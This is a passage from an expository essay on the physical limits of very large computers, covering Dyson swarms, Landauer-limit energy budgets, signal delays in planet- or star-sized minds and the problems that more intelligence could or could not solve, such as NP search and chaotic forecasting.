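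Bradbury's figure for the energy per operation no longer looks ambitious. Gurses collects published energies for a single switching event, and they range from 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ to 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, which includes Bradbury's figure. But a computer also uses energy for memory, wiring and its other parts. With all of these included, El Capitan, the supercomputer that led the TOP500 ranking through 2025, uses about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each bit of its results. At that efficiency, the whole Sun would support only about 1.5 × 10³⁹ operations per second. The estimates for one star therefore differ by a factor of about a hundred million, depending on how efficient the computers are.

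### Hot computers and cold ones

The Landauer limit falls with temperature, so it might seem best to make a star-sized computer as cold as possible. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, worked out what this would cost in material. A Dyson swarm has to radiate as much energy as it receives, because otherwise it would heat up until it came apart. To radiate the same power at a lower temperature, it needs a larger surface. For a complete shell of radius R around a star of radius R★ and surface temperature T★, the temperature is

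T = T★ √(R★/R).

A shell around the Sun at 300 K would have to be 1.7 times as far out as the Earth, beyond the orbit of Mars. Its maximum rate of computation is

r = (4/3) × (L / k ln 2) × (1/T − 1/T★),

where L is the star's power output. The factor of 4/3 arises because radiation carries away a third more entropy than the same amount of heat flowing by contact. The term 1/T★ allows for the entropy that sunlight already has when it arrives, which the shell must also get rid of. At 300 K these corrections raise the simple estimate from 1.3 to 1.7 × 10⁴⁷ erasures per second. Applying Wright's formula at other temperatures, and assuming that mass is proportional to surface area, gives these results:

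| Temperature | Radius (Earth–Sun distances) | Erasures per second | Mass (300 K shell = 1) | Erasures per unit of mass (300 K shell = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 0.15 | 4.4 × 10⁴⁶ | 0.008 | 32 |
| 300 K | 1.7 | 1.7 × 10⁴⁷ | 1 | 1 |
| 100 K | 15 | 5.2 × 10⁴⁷ | 81 | 0.04 |
| 30 K | 170 | 1.8 × 10⁴⁸ | 10,000 | 0.001 |

A colder shell does more computation per joule but less per kilogram. Doubling the mass of a large shell raises its rate of computation by only about 20%. A shell one centimetre thick at the Earth's distance from the Sun would take roughly the mass of the Earth, so Wright expects that builders who need to economize on material would make their swarms small and fairly hot. The first few satellites should orbit as close to the star as their parts can tolerate, because at that stage catching more light matters more than using it efficiently.

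Wright also found that Bradbury's nested layers add no computation at the Landauer limit. In the formula, an inner shell at temperature T₁ contributes computation proportional to 1/T₁ − 1/T★, and an outer shell at T₂ contributes 1/T₂ − 1/T₁. The T₁ terms cancel in the sum, leaving exactly what the outer shell would have achieved alone. With less efficient engines, adding the inner shell reduces the total.

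Nesting can help computers that run far above the limit, where an operation takes the same energy at any temperature, because each layer can reuse the same energy. In Wright's example, five shells at temperatures from 1,000 K down to 10 K do useful work equal to about 3.6 times the star's output, and infinitely many shells would raise that to about 5.4 times. Bradbury's design therefore makes sense at the efficiency he assumed, but the advantage of nesting would disappear as the hardware approached the limit.

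### Comparison with a human brain

No one knows how many operations a human brain performs per second, partly because it is unclear what to count. A common estimate counts signals between nerve cells. A brain has very roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions that pass on these signals, and each may be active about once a second on average. If each signal counts as one operation, a brain performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations per second. The true figure could be lower if many signals are redundant, or much higher if the chemistry inside each cell contributes to thought.

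The Landauer limit provides a firmer upper bound. At 20 watts and 310 K, a brain can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second, which is several million times the count of signals.

A Matrioshka brain performing 10⁴² operations per second would match 10²⁷ human brains using the lower figure for the brain, or about 1.5 × 10²⁰ using the upper one. Even the smaller number is almost 20 billion times the population of the Earth. A swarm at the Landauer limit would match about 10³² brains using the lower figure, or 2 × 10²⁵ using the upper one. These ratios are rough because a signal between nerve cells and the flip of a switch are different kinds of event. El Capitan uses as much energy for one 64-bit calculation as about 26,000 flips of a modern switch, and imitating a synapse might take many such calculations. But no plausible correction would reduce the capacity of a star-sized computer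 to that of all human brains combined.

### Musk's millionth of the Sun

In June 2026 Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, claimed that a millionth of the Sun's power would give more than a million times humanity's intelligence. That is 3.8 × 10²⁰ watts, about 20 million times humanity's energy supply in 2025. It is also about 2.4 billion times the 1.6 × 10¹¹ watts that eight billion brains use, so Musk's figure would be too low if intelligence were proportional to power. The computers would have to be in space, because they would use about 3,000 times the power the Earth absorbs from the Sun.

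But watts are a poor guide even to how much a computer computes. ENIAC, an electronic computer of the 1940s, drew 150 kilowatts. El Capitan draws about 200 times as much but, by Gurses's way of counting, performs about 700 trillion times as many operations per second.

The number of operations a computer performs is a poor guide to its intelligence, because what those operations achieve depends on the program. Brute-force approximations of AIXI gain little from much more computing power, while a better algorithm can achieve more on the same hardware. Musk's figure, like Lovelock's "millions of times more intelligent", also has no unit.

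The claim can be checked if it means a million times as many human-level minds as there are people. That would be 8 × 10¹⁵ minds, with about 48 kilowatts for each. A current AI server with eight processors draws about 10 kilowatts, so the claim would hold if a human-level mind could run on fewer than five such servers, which is quite possible. If the claim held, it would show that the power could support a vast population of minds, but not that together they could solve problems that no number of people could.

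### Whether thinking could last for ever

A swarm can run only as long as its star shines. In "Time Without End" (1979), Dyson argued that thought could continue forever after the stars had gone out, using a finite supply of energy. Krauss and Starkman explained his reasoning and then disputed it in "Life, The Universe, and Nothing" (2000).

Dyson assumed that thinking depends on how matter is arranged and not on what kind of matter it is, so life could move into colder and colder bodies. A creature at half the temperature would think half as fast. Each thought would also take half as much energy, so the creature would use a quarter of the power. By cooling down as the universe does, it could get more and more thought from each joule.

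The difficulty is waste heat. The power the creature uses falls as the square of its temperature, T, but the most heat it can radiate falls as T³, so below some temperature it can no longer cool itself. Dyson's solution was for the creature to hibernate, thinking only part of the time but radiating heat all the time. If the fraction of time it spends awake is proportional to T, its average rate of thought is proportional to T² and its average use of power to T³. If T then falls as 1/√t, where t is the age of the universe, the rate of thought falls as 1/t and power as 1/t^1.5, so the total amount of thought grows without limit while the total energy used remains finite.

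Krauss and Starkman replied that this cannot work in the universe we appear to live in. Astronomers had recently found that cosmic expansion is accelerating. If the acceleration comes from a constant energy of empty space, as the evidence then suggested, space will always contain faint radiation at a fixed temperature. A creature can't cool below that temperature without using energy for refrigeration, so the energy needed for each thought stops falling and a finite supply eventually runs out.

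They also argued that Dyson's plan would fail in any universe that expands forever. A hibernating creature needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and will eventually break with no one awake to repair it. Reversible computing doesn't help either, because a finite system has finite memory and must erase something to think anything new. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson later answered that analog computers could escape the argument against digital ones, but not if the accelerated expansion continues. The objection from acceleration is therefore stronger. Still, the limits that Krauss and Starkman found are more than 10⁵⁰ years away.

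Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, proposed that if the total amount of thought is finite, a civilisation should wait for the universe to cool before doing its thinking. The radiation left over from the Big Bang now has a temperature of about 2.7 K. In about 1.4 trillion years it will have fallen below the fixed minimum, about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K. At the Landauer limit, a joule would then erase 10³⁰ times as many bits as it does at today's background temperature. The energy in the Earth's mass alone could then power more computation than burning the whole observable universe could now. A civilisation would therefore gather its resources and go dormant, and Sandberg and colleagues offered this as a reason why we see no aliens.

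Sandberg and colleagues' figures show that the usable gain would be much smaller than 10³⁰. Computers heat up as they work, so one could stay close to the minimum temperature only by working extremely slowly. In the coldest case, a civilisation with the resources of a supercluster of galaxies could achieve 10¹¹⁵ erasures in total, but would have to wait about 100 quadrillion years after each one. Sandberg and colleagues thought it more realistic to run at 10⁻⁸ K, since cooling below that temperature no longer reduces errors. The universe will reach that temperature in about 270 billion years. The gain over today's background would then be a factor of about 270 million, and the total would be about 10⁹³ erasures.

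Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, rejected the reason for waiting. Bennett is the same Charles Bennett who showed that computers can work reversibly. They argue that erasing a bit moves entropy somewhere else, but not necessarily into the background radiation. An engine running between two bodies at different temperatures can power the erasing of bits and deposit the entropy in the colder body, until the two temperatures are equal. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far the bodies are from equilibrium with each other, not on the temperature of the sky, so nothing is gained by waiting.

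This objection seems right for the universe as it is now, which is full of hot stars and cold matter. Bennett and colleagues agree that waiting would be worthwhile once a civilisation controlled all the matter it could reach and had used up every temperature difference within it. They also warn that their model, like the proposal they criticise, leaves out much of the physics of an expanding universe.

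Their argument also counts against Dyson swarms. A swarm that radiates its heat into the open sky at 300 K puts entropy where no one can retrieve it, and so loses computation that a more careful civilisation could have done later. Such a civilisation would keep its waste entropy in matter it controls. When that matter was full, it could use a little more to build an insulated container, trap some of the cold background radiation inside and put the entropy there. For Bennett and colleagues, the cooling of the universe is therefore a reason to take control of as much matter as possible, even matter useless as fuel.

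## Whether a mind as large as a planet or a star could act as one

More matter gives a mind more computing capacity, but it also puts the mind's parts farther from one another, and no signal between them can travel faster than light. The time a signal needs to cross a system is its latency. For a computer the size of the Earth, which is 12,742 kilometres across, the latency is

12,742 km ÷ 299,792 km/s ≈ 0.042 seconds.

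A person would hardly notice a delay of 42 milliseconds. To a mind that thinks a million times faster than we do, it would seem like about 12 hours, and the answer to a question would take a day to come back. The same division gives the delays for other sizes:

| System | Distance | Delay | How long it would seem at a million times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large data centre | 300 metres, side to side | 1 microsecond | 1 second |
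| Earth-sized computer | 12,742 km, side to side | 42 milliseconds | 12 hours |
| Swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun | 300 million km, side to side | 17 minutes | 32 years |
| Swarm one parsec in radius | 3.3 light years, edge to centre | 3.3 years | 3.3 million years |

Brains have delays too. Signals in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, travel at about 2 metres per second, so they take 50 milliseconds to cover ten centimetres. Light crosses the Earth in slightly less time. An Earth-sized computer that thought at human speed could therefore be about as closely connected as a brain. Delay becomes a problem for larger or faster minds.

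### Why a fast mind has to be small

Neuroscientists think that distant parts of the brain pool their information by briefly firing in rhythm. Shainline (2018), in *The largest cognitive systems will be optoelectronic*, reasoned that two nerve cells can do this only if a signal gets from one to the other within a single cycle. The greatest possible width of the system is then

d = v/f,

where v is the speed of the signals and f is the number of cycles per second. At 2 metres per second and 6 cycles per second, d is 33 centimetres. A human cortex laid out flat would cover a square about 31 centimetres on a side, so the rule fits well. The fit is looser than it looks, though, since the rhythm in question ranges from 4 to 8 cycles per second, which would allow anything from 25 to 50 centimetres. With light in place of nerve signals, a network the size of a data centre could run at a million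 cycles per second, and one that spanned the Earth could run at a few.

Eighteen years before he proposed that civilisations should wait for a colder universe, Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, compared the delay with the time that one step of processing takes. His ratio is

S = length / (signal speed × time per step),

which is roughly the number of steps one part completes while it waits for a signal from another. He put the human brain at about 1 and the Internet at about 3. For the brain he assumed signals of 100 metres per second, but Shainline notes that the dense wiring of the cortex has no room for fibres that fast. At 2 metres per second, S would be 50. So a brain can evidently tolerate some waiting.

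Sandberg estimated that a mind like ours, running at normal speed, could spread over 30,000 kilometres before it had to slow down to keep its parts synchronized. For a mind running a million times faster, the limit would be 30 metres.

### Sandberg's three designs

To show what physics might allow, Sandberg sketched three giant computers.

| Design | Form | Radius | Typical delay | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
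| Zeus | solid sphere of diamond-like carbon | 9,000 km | 0.03 seconds | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Uranos | Dyson swarm around a star like the Sun | 150 million km | 660 seconds | 6.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| Chronos | sphere of quark matter, far denser than an atomic nucleus | 100 km | 0.0003 seconds | 3 × 10²⁰ |

Zeus has 1.8 times the mass of the Earth and could hardly be bigger, because beyond a radius of about 9,760 kilometres the pressure inside would break the bonds between its atoms. Its processors occupy a layer only 1,350 metres thick at the surface, and optical links fill almost everything beneath. A larger computer also has to use a greater share of its space for links to keep its parts equally well connected. The number of processors in a solid computer grows as the cube of its radius, but the links between distant processors also get longer, so the total volume of the links grows as the fourth power.

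Uranos has far more energy than Zeus and could erase about 30 trillion times as many bits per second, but its parts are much farther apart. Chronos is the smallest of the three but the most spread out by Sandberg's measure, because its steps are so short that 3 × 10²⁰ of them pass while a signal crosses it. It is also the least believable, because a non-rotating body of its mass would become a black hole at any radius below about 740,000 kilometres. Sandberg relied on rotation to prevent this but did not show that it could for a sphere more than 7,000 times smaller than that limit.

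Sandberg conjectured that a mind with many more layers than a human brain could be much larger and still be unified at the top. A human brain as a whole takes hundreds of milliseconds to respond, but people can react faster because quick low-level systems handle most of the response and slower ones regulate them. People even feel that they consciously started actions that began several hundred milliseconds before they were aware of them. In the larger mind Sandberg proposed, the highest layer would be very slow but would also experience itself as acting in real time.

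This comparison is imperfect because the systems that keep a person balanced are not minds, and they work alone for only a fraction of a second. A planet-sized part of the swarm would be a mind in its own right. At a million times human speed, it could have decades' worth of its own thoughts between messages from the far side of the swarm.

Slowing the whole computer down lets a larger region stay in step, but it also lets the computer grow even more, so it can end up more divided. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* works through a case in which the processors run at 3% of full speed. They then give off a thousandth of the heat, so the computer can be a thousand times wider before it overheats. Longer steps also give signals more time to travel, but the region that can stay in step becomes only about 32 times wider. If the builders use all the extra room, the computer has about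 32,000 times as many separate regions as before.

### Swarms around giant black holes

About 25 researchers in fields from astrophysics to philosophy met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 3 and 4 June 2025 to discuss still larger minds. The group included Sandberg and the philosopher Susan Schneider. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes these minds as machine intelligences that draw their energy from supermassive black holes, which have a million to a billion times the mass of the Sun and lie at the centres of galaxies. Gas falling towards such a black hole forms a hot disc, which can shine more than 200 billion times as brightly as the Sun.

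The brighter a black hole is, the farther out a swarm of computers must orbit to stay cool. Around a hole of a million solar masses that is taking in gas at about its maximum rate, the computers would have to orbit roughly a parsec away to stay at 300 K. The black hole at the centre of the Milky Way is much dimmer, so a swarm could orbit it at about 100 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, and light would reach the centre in 14 hours. Builders therefore have to choose between more power and shorter delays. Curtis and colleagues suggest that delay may matter more than power in deciding whether the result is one mind or a loose federation.

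Any mind as large as a planet or a star would probably think at several rates. Fast controllers would sit near the collectors, a few coordinators would serve each ring of the swarm, and a single slow process might link the whole system. The faster layers would do most of the computation, but the slower ones could shape their goals over time.

The workshop's motto for programming such a mind was "map locally, reduce rarely". In computing, mapping means doing the same work separately on many pieces of data, and reducing means combining the results. Each part of the swarm would do as much as it could locally and join a swarm-wide exchange only when the results required one. This method suits a search for better designs. Each region could test its own variants for centuries, then trade the best of them when its orbit brought it near another region, and the failure of one region would not stop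 the rest. But distant processors cannot speed up a long calculation in which each step needs the result of the one before. Curtis and colleagues suggest beaming energy to a few compact sites for such calculations.

Large amounts of data are another difficulty, because even a good radio or laser link can carry only so many bits per second. The swarm could instead load the data onto a physical store and send it along an orbit, much as people sometimes post hard drives. The store matches the beam when it holds

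I = 2πC √(R³/GM)

bits. C is the capacity of the beam in bits per second, R is the radius of the orbit, M is the mass of the black hole and G is the gravitational constant. Everything in the formula except C is simply the time that one orbit takes, so I is the amount the beam could send in that time. For a swarm one parsec in radius around a hole of ten million solar masses, an orbit takes about 30,000 years. In that time a beam carrying a few billion bits per second would send roughly a zettabyte, or 10²¹ bytes. A store that held more would move data faster than the beam.

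The break-even figure is for a single beam, and a thousand beams would raise it a thousandfold. More importantly, a beam's first bits reach even the far side of the swarm within seven years, while all the data in a courier's store arrives thousands of years later. Couriers could therefore stock a distant archive but do little to help the swarm think as one.

### Coherent and incoherent minds

Curtis and colleagues call a Dyson Mind coherent if its computers, and the structures that support them, remain parts of one entity. Coherence would require builders to keep the same purpose for tens of thousands of years, because they would have to add to the swarm piece by piece. An incoherent mind is more like an ecosystem. Its clusters of computers have their own histories and strategies, cooperate or compete, and may share little beyond a way of exchanging messages. It could still show collective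 intelligence, as an ant colony does. Mixtures are possible, since a coherent mind might let part of itself become independent.

According to Curtis and colleagues, a coherent mind may have no maximum size, provided that its design can adapt to ever longer delays. Shainline imagined computers built from asteroids and linked by light, each running at between a thousand and 20 million cycles per second. He thought that, with delays of several seconds or more between them, they would form a community of minds rather than a single mind, and that their messages would resemble speech between people. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) takes the same view, in passing, of a galaxy-sized system.

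Several theories of consciousness tie the unity of experience to signals that pass back and forth between parts. Sendall (2025), in *Event Horizons, Spacetime Geometry, and the Limits of Integrated Consciousness*, considers what follows if these signals must make the round trip within a certain time. If the longest round trip exceeds that time, unity fails even though every part still works, which Sendall calls a coherence timeout. For the 100 to 500 milliseconds typical of brains, parts exchanging signals at the speed of light could be at most 15,000 to 75,000 kilometres apart. Sendall does not endorse any of these theories, and a system might act as one without having unified experience.

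Much of this disagreement is about how fast a mind must think. Neither Shainline's rule nor Sendall's condition requires a mind to work as fast as a brain, and one that took a century over each thought could be light years wide. If a mind can be arbitrarily slow, the only firm limit on its size comes from the accelerating expansion of space, which will eventually prevent very distant galaxies from exchanging signals.

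But a mind that slow would have few thoughts as a whole. In a galaxy 100,000 light years across, an exchange between opposite edges takes 200,000 years. Ten billion years would allow 50,000 exchanges, about the number of thoughts a person would have in seven hours at two per second. The parts could do an enormous amount of thinking in the meantime, but separately. Shainline's description better fits a mind that has to think quickly.

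### What would make it one mind

The problem of counting minds arises with existing software. *How to Count AIs* (2026) asks whether seventeen instances of Claude are one agent or seventeen, and proposes counting agents by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. Genewein and colleagues avoid the problem by setting the standard for ASI so high that it doesn't matter whether an individual or a collective meets it. They also imagine "super-collectives" of very similar systems that continuously share what they learn, even over large distances.

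Shared goals are the easiest kind of unity to establish over long distances, because every part can carry a copy of them. *Interstellar communication network. I. Overview and assumptions* (2019) describes a group mind as an entity that pursues aligned objectives without destructive competition or war. That description seems too broad, because it can also fit two allied countries at peace, which no one considers a single mind.

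Shared memory is harder to maintain. All parts of a swarm could hold the same archive, but news from the far side would always arrive late. In a swarm one parsec in radius, it could take up to 6.5 years to arrive. In that time, a region thinking a million times faster than we do would have had 6.5 million years' worth of its own thoughts. The faster the parts think, the smaller the share of their knowledge they have in common.

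Joint decisions are the most demanding and relevant test of whether a mind acts as one. Parts that decide together must first copy information to one another, and according to *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023), this copying limits how quickly a distributed system can guarantee a response. Identical programs could reach the same decision without exchanging messages if they had the same evidence, but distant parts observe different things.

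By this test, a swarm can be one mind for slow questions and many minds for urgent ones. A swarm one parsec in radius could decide as a whole whether to move to another black hole, because that choice can wait for centuries. If debris were about to hit one of its collectors, the computers nearby would have to decide by themselves what to do.

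## Which problems more intelligence would solve

A mind that could act as one across a planet or a star could think an enormous amount, but thinking removes only some of the obstacles to solving a problem. A cure for ageing also needs trials, and a peace treaty needs governments willing to sign it. It helps to sort problems by what is still needed to solve them.

| What is missing | Example | What a hyperintelligent mind would add | What would still stand in its way |
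|---|---|---|---|
| An idea | a proof of a famous conjecture | a faster and wider search, perhaps with concepts people lack | sometimes nothing |
| Computation | the shortest route through thousands of cities | better algorithms and far more hardware | searches that grow exponentially |
| Data | whether a drug slows ageing | better experiments, and more insight from each result | experiments that run at their own pace |
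| Construction | a Dyson swarm | better designs, and machines that build machines | energy, materials and time |
| Agreement on aims | who should own a disputed territory | compromises no one had thought of | people who want incompatible things |
| Logical possibility | a program that can tell whether any program will stop | nothing | a proof that no such program exists |

Most practical problems belong in several rows, and the slowest obstacle sets the pace.

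### What such a mind might deliver

In his 2009 essay, Bostrom argued that human brain power is probably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. A superintelligence could therefore quickly develop many technologies that are possible in theory. His examples include molecular manufacturing, medical nanotechnology, the transfer of human minds to computers, and weapons of all kinds. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), he calls the end point of this development technological maturity, a condition in which a civilisation has about as much control over nature as anyone could ever achieve. The term does not imply any date for reaching it. Even a mature civilisation could not send a signal faster than light or give everyone the highest social rank.

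No known law of physics forbids repairing an old body, so a technologically mature civilisation could presumably stop ageing. It is less clear what any particular machine could do. Genewein and colleagues list the fundamental limits on a superintelligence and conclude that we cannot tell from them whether it could cure ageing. Biologists disagree about what causes ageing, and a better theory would help resolve that, but someone would still have to show that a treatment works. If a drug were meant to add ten years to the lives of healthy sixty-year-olds, a trial that waited for enough of them to die would take decades, however quickly the drug was designed. A blood test that predicted lifespan would shorten the trial, though researchers would first need evidence that its predictions were accurate.

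Fundamental physics is short of data as well as ideas. Physicists have no accepted theory that covers both gravity and quantum mechanics, and the candidates probably differ most clearly at energies about 10¹⁵ times those of the Large Hadron Collider. An accelerator ring that reached such energies with magnets no stronger than the collider's would be roughly 2,500 light years around. A cleverer mind might find an easier test or notice something in existing data. Einstein, after all, needed very little data to arrive at general relativity. But if two theories give the same predictions for every observation made so far, thinking harder can show which is simpler but not which is true. Even the head of Physical Superintelligence, a start-up that builds AI tools for research, accepts that conclusions in physics need experimental confirmation, according to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year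 quantum computing problem*.

New materials are more promising, because a laboratory can often test a sample in days. Much of the difficulty is computational. The amount of data needed to describe interacting electrons exactly grows exponentially with the number of electrons, so ordinary computers have to approximate. Physicists have known since 1986 that some ceramics conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures, but they still do not agree on why. A mind that worked out the reason, or built a large quantum computer to simulate the electrons, could search for better ceramics in software and make only the best few.

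Philosophy is harder to place in the table. Torres (2014), in *Transhumanism and Philosophy*, argued that the field has made little or no significant progress on causation, knowledge, meaning or consciousness. The human brain may lack the concepts needed to answer these questions, just as a dog lacks the concepts needed to understand a stock market. A superintelligence with more concepts might find the same questions easy. Torres also saw a use for a mind that was merely faster and had a better memory. No scholar can learn more than a small fraction of what humanity knows, so no one can see how it all fits together, but such a mind could take in all of it.

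The claim about memory is safer because it doesn't depend on there being concepts that no one can describe. Philosophers may also disagree because they mean different things by "cause" or "knowledge", in which case there is no hidden answer to find. A machine could argue for a theory of consciousness, but philosophy has no experiment that could decisively test it.

### What logic rules out

A hyperintelligent mind that ran on a computer would be a program, so it could not solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop. Suppose that a program H could always do this. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then runs forever if H predicts that D will stop, and stops if H predicts that D will run forever. H is wrong about D in both cases, so H cannot exist.

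This rules out a method that works for every program, but a mind may still find the answer for a particular one. For example, a program could search for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis and stop if it finds one. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. By 2021 mathematicians had checked trillions of these zeros without finding an exception, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. Only a proof, not more checking, could show that the search would never end, and in November 2026 a mathematician working with an AI system announced one.

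The halting problem also affects machines that design other machines. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever do some forbidden thing. But a designer can choose to build only programs that come with a proof of good behaviour.

Gödel's incompleteness theorem sets a related limit on proof. For any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic and that a computer could list, some true statements about whole numbers do not follow from the axioms. Adding one of these statements as a new axiom does not remove the limit, because other true statements do not follow from the larger set. A hyperintelligent mind might choose better axioms than people have, but its axioms would never be complete.

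Scientific American's *What Would a Machine as Smart as God Want?* recounts a 1993 interview in which Freeman Dyson was encouraged by the idea that the search for knowledge would never end. He said that mathematics is open-ended and that physics, whose laws are mathematical, plausibly is too. The step from mathematics to physics is doubtful, because a short list of rules can have immense consequences, as in chess. Physics might likewise have a short list of laws that someone could finish finding, even if no one could ever work out everything that follows from them.

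### Searches too large for any machine

Many problems have answers that are easy to check but seem hard to find. Anyone can add up the distances on a delivery route to check whether it is under 500 kilometres, but a planner may have to search a vast number of possibilities to find such a route. Computer scientists call the class of problems with quickly checkable "yes" answers NP. The problems that a computer can also solve quickly form the class P, where "quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for everything in NP. Most experts believe no such method exists, but no one has proved it.

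Suppose that a problem consists of n yes-or-no choices and that the only way to solve it is to try every combination. There are 2ⁿ combinations. A Dyson swarm at the Landauer limit could make about 10⁴⁷ tries per second, if each try cost no more than erasing one bit. Ten billion years, about the lifetime of the Sun, is 3.2 × 10¹⁷ seconds, so the swarm could make

10⁴⁷ × 3.2 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 3.2 × 10⁶⁴ ≈ 2²¹⁴

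tries. It would exhaust a search over about 214 choices. A second swarm around a second star would raise the number to 215. Even the 10⁹³ erasures that Sandberg and colleagues thought a civilisation could get from a supercluster of galaxies would be enough for only about 309.

A quantum computer can search 2ⁿ combinations in about 2^(n/2) steps, and no quantum method can do better on a search with no structure to exploit. This speedup would raise the swarm's limit to about 428 choices if the swarm could take all its steps one after another. In practice, it would have to divide the steps among many processors and would lose part of the gain.

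In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked whether some other physical process could get around this difficulty. A soap film between two glass plates, for instance, tends to settle into a short network connecting the pegs that hold the plates apart, and finding the shortest such network is very hard. Aaronson tried the experiment and found that the film could settle into one that was not the shortest. He also considered leaving a computer running while its owner travelled at nearly the speed of light and returned, having aged very little, to collect the answer. The traveller would need an exponentially large amount of energy to skip an exponentially long calculation this way. Aaronson didn't believe any of the proposals he examined would work, and he suggested treating the hardness of NP-complete problems as a principle of physics, like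 the ban on signals faster than light.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A better algorithm can help much more than a bigger machine. The standard NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, is to determine whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Before 2026, the best methods with a proven guarantee took roughly 1.31ⁿ steps. With those methods, the swarm could handle about 550 variables instead of 214.

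The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) set a limit on how far this kind of improvement could go. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that there is some constant c above zero for which every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Hundreds of papers relied on this to argue that other problems have no fast solution. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the hypothesis false, and Anthropic later released a proof of its own. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Apart from a much smaller factor, it is

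2^(O(n log log n / √log n)).

The O stands for an unknown constant. Because √log n eventually grows faster than log log n, the exponent shrinks as a fraction of n and so falls below cn for every positive c.

It falls extremely slowly. If the constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent does not drop to half of n until n reaches 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, which is more variables than the Milky Way has atoms. Fortnow also points out that the algorithm brings nothing new for many other NP problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many extra variables. OpenAI cautioned that practical improvements would need significant further research, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Models Produce Breakthrough Mathematical Proofs and Results*.

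The refutation is probably correct. OpenAI checked its proof with Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT agreed to examine the proof, but said that no one should take their involvement as certification, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. They had not given a verdict by 7 November, when *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) appeared. But two outside computer scientists, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, had already published simpler proofs, which suggests that people can follow the idea and that it works. Fortnow had not checked the proof himself but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false.

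The result also slightly weakens the case that P and NP differ. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Fortnow's co-author Bill Gasarch posted notes from about two years earlier. One of his reasons for believing that P and NP differ was that many people had looked for a fast method and failed, which is the same kind of evidence that had supported the ETH. Gasarch found it more persuasive that a fast method for one NP-complete problem would quickly solve every problem in NP, and that reason still stands. If P equaled NP and the method were practical, finding a proof of reasonable length would become about as easy as checking one.

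### Why the worst case often doesn't matter

In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route through 24,978 places in Sweden. The best known general method guarantees the shortest route through n places in about 2ⁿ steps, which here is a number with more than 7,500 digits. Yet by May 2004 researchers had proved that no shorter route existed, using the equivalent of about 85 years on a single computer of the time. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) describes how they did it. Within three months of Helsgaun's discovery they knew that any improvement would be less than a hundredth of one per cent. They spent the remaining year ruling out even that, though a delivery company could have used the route straight away.

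A worst-case limit applies to the hardest possible examples, and practical problems are rarely that hard. Industrial programs routinely solve SAT problems with millions of variables, because problems that come from real circuits or timetables have patterns that a program can exploit. Protein folding is NP-complete in some simplified models, but real proteins usually fold within seconds, and AlphaFold predicts many of their shapes well. Aaronson noted that evolution would have favoured proteins that fold easily.

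Codes are an exception, because their designers choose hard examples. A 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, and in ten billion years the swarm could try less than a trillionth of them. A hyperintelligent mind would have to find a weakness in the code instead. It might succeed, since no one has proved that the codes in common use have none. The refutation of the ETH does not break these codes directly, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*.

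### Forecasts of chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If the error doubles every d days, a forecast stays useful for

T = d × log₂(largest acceptable error / initial error).

Measuring the starting conditions a million times more accurately makes the initial error a million times smaller, so the error must double about 20 more times to grow as large as before. This extends the forecast by about 20 doubling times, regardless of its original length. If errors double every two days, a ten-day forecast becomes a fifty-day one. Another millionfold improvement adds only another 40 days.

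Even this is too optimistic for weather. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small eddies grow much faster than errors in large storms and soon spread to them. Each improvement in measurement then extends the forecast by less than the last, and forecasts may have a limit of a few weeks that no instrument could extend. Planets are far more predictable. Errors in the forecast orbits of the inner planets grow about 2.7-fold every five million years, so a millionfold improvement in measurement would extend the forecast by about 70 million years.

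A hyperintelligent mind could still predict averages, which is how scientists forecast climate without knowing the weather on a given day. It could also try to steer a chaotic system, where a small push at the right time can have a large effect. But to choose a push, it would have to predict what would happen with and without that push, so it could plan only a short time ahead and would have to keep making corrections.

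### The mathematical results of 2026

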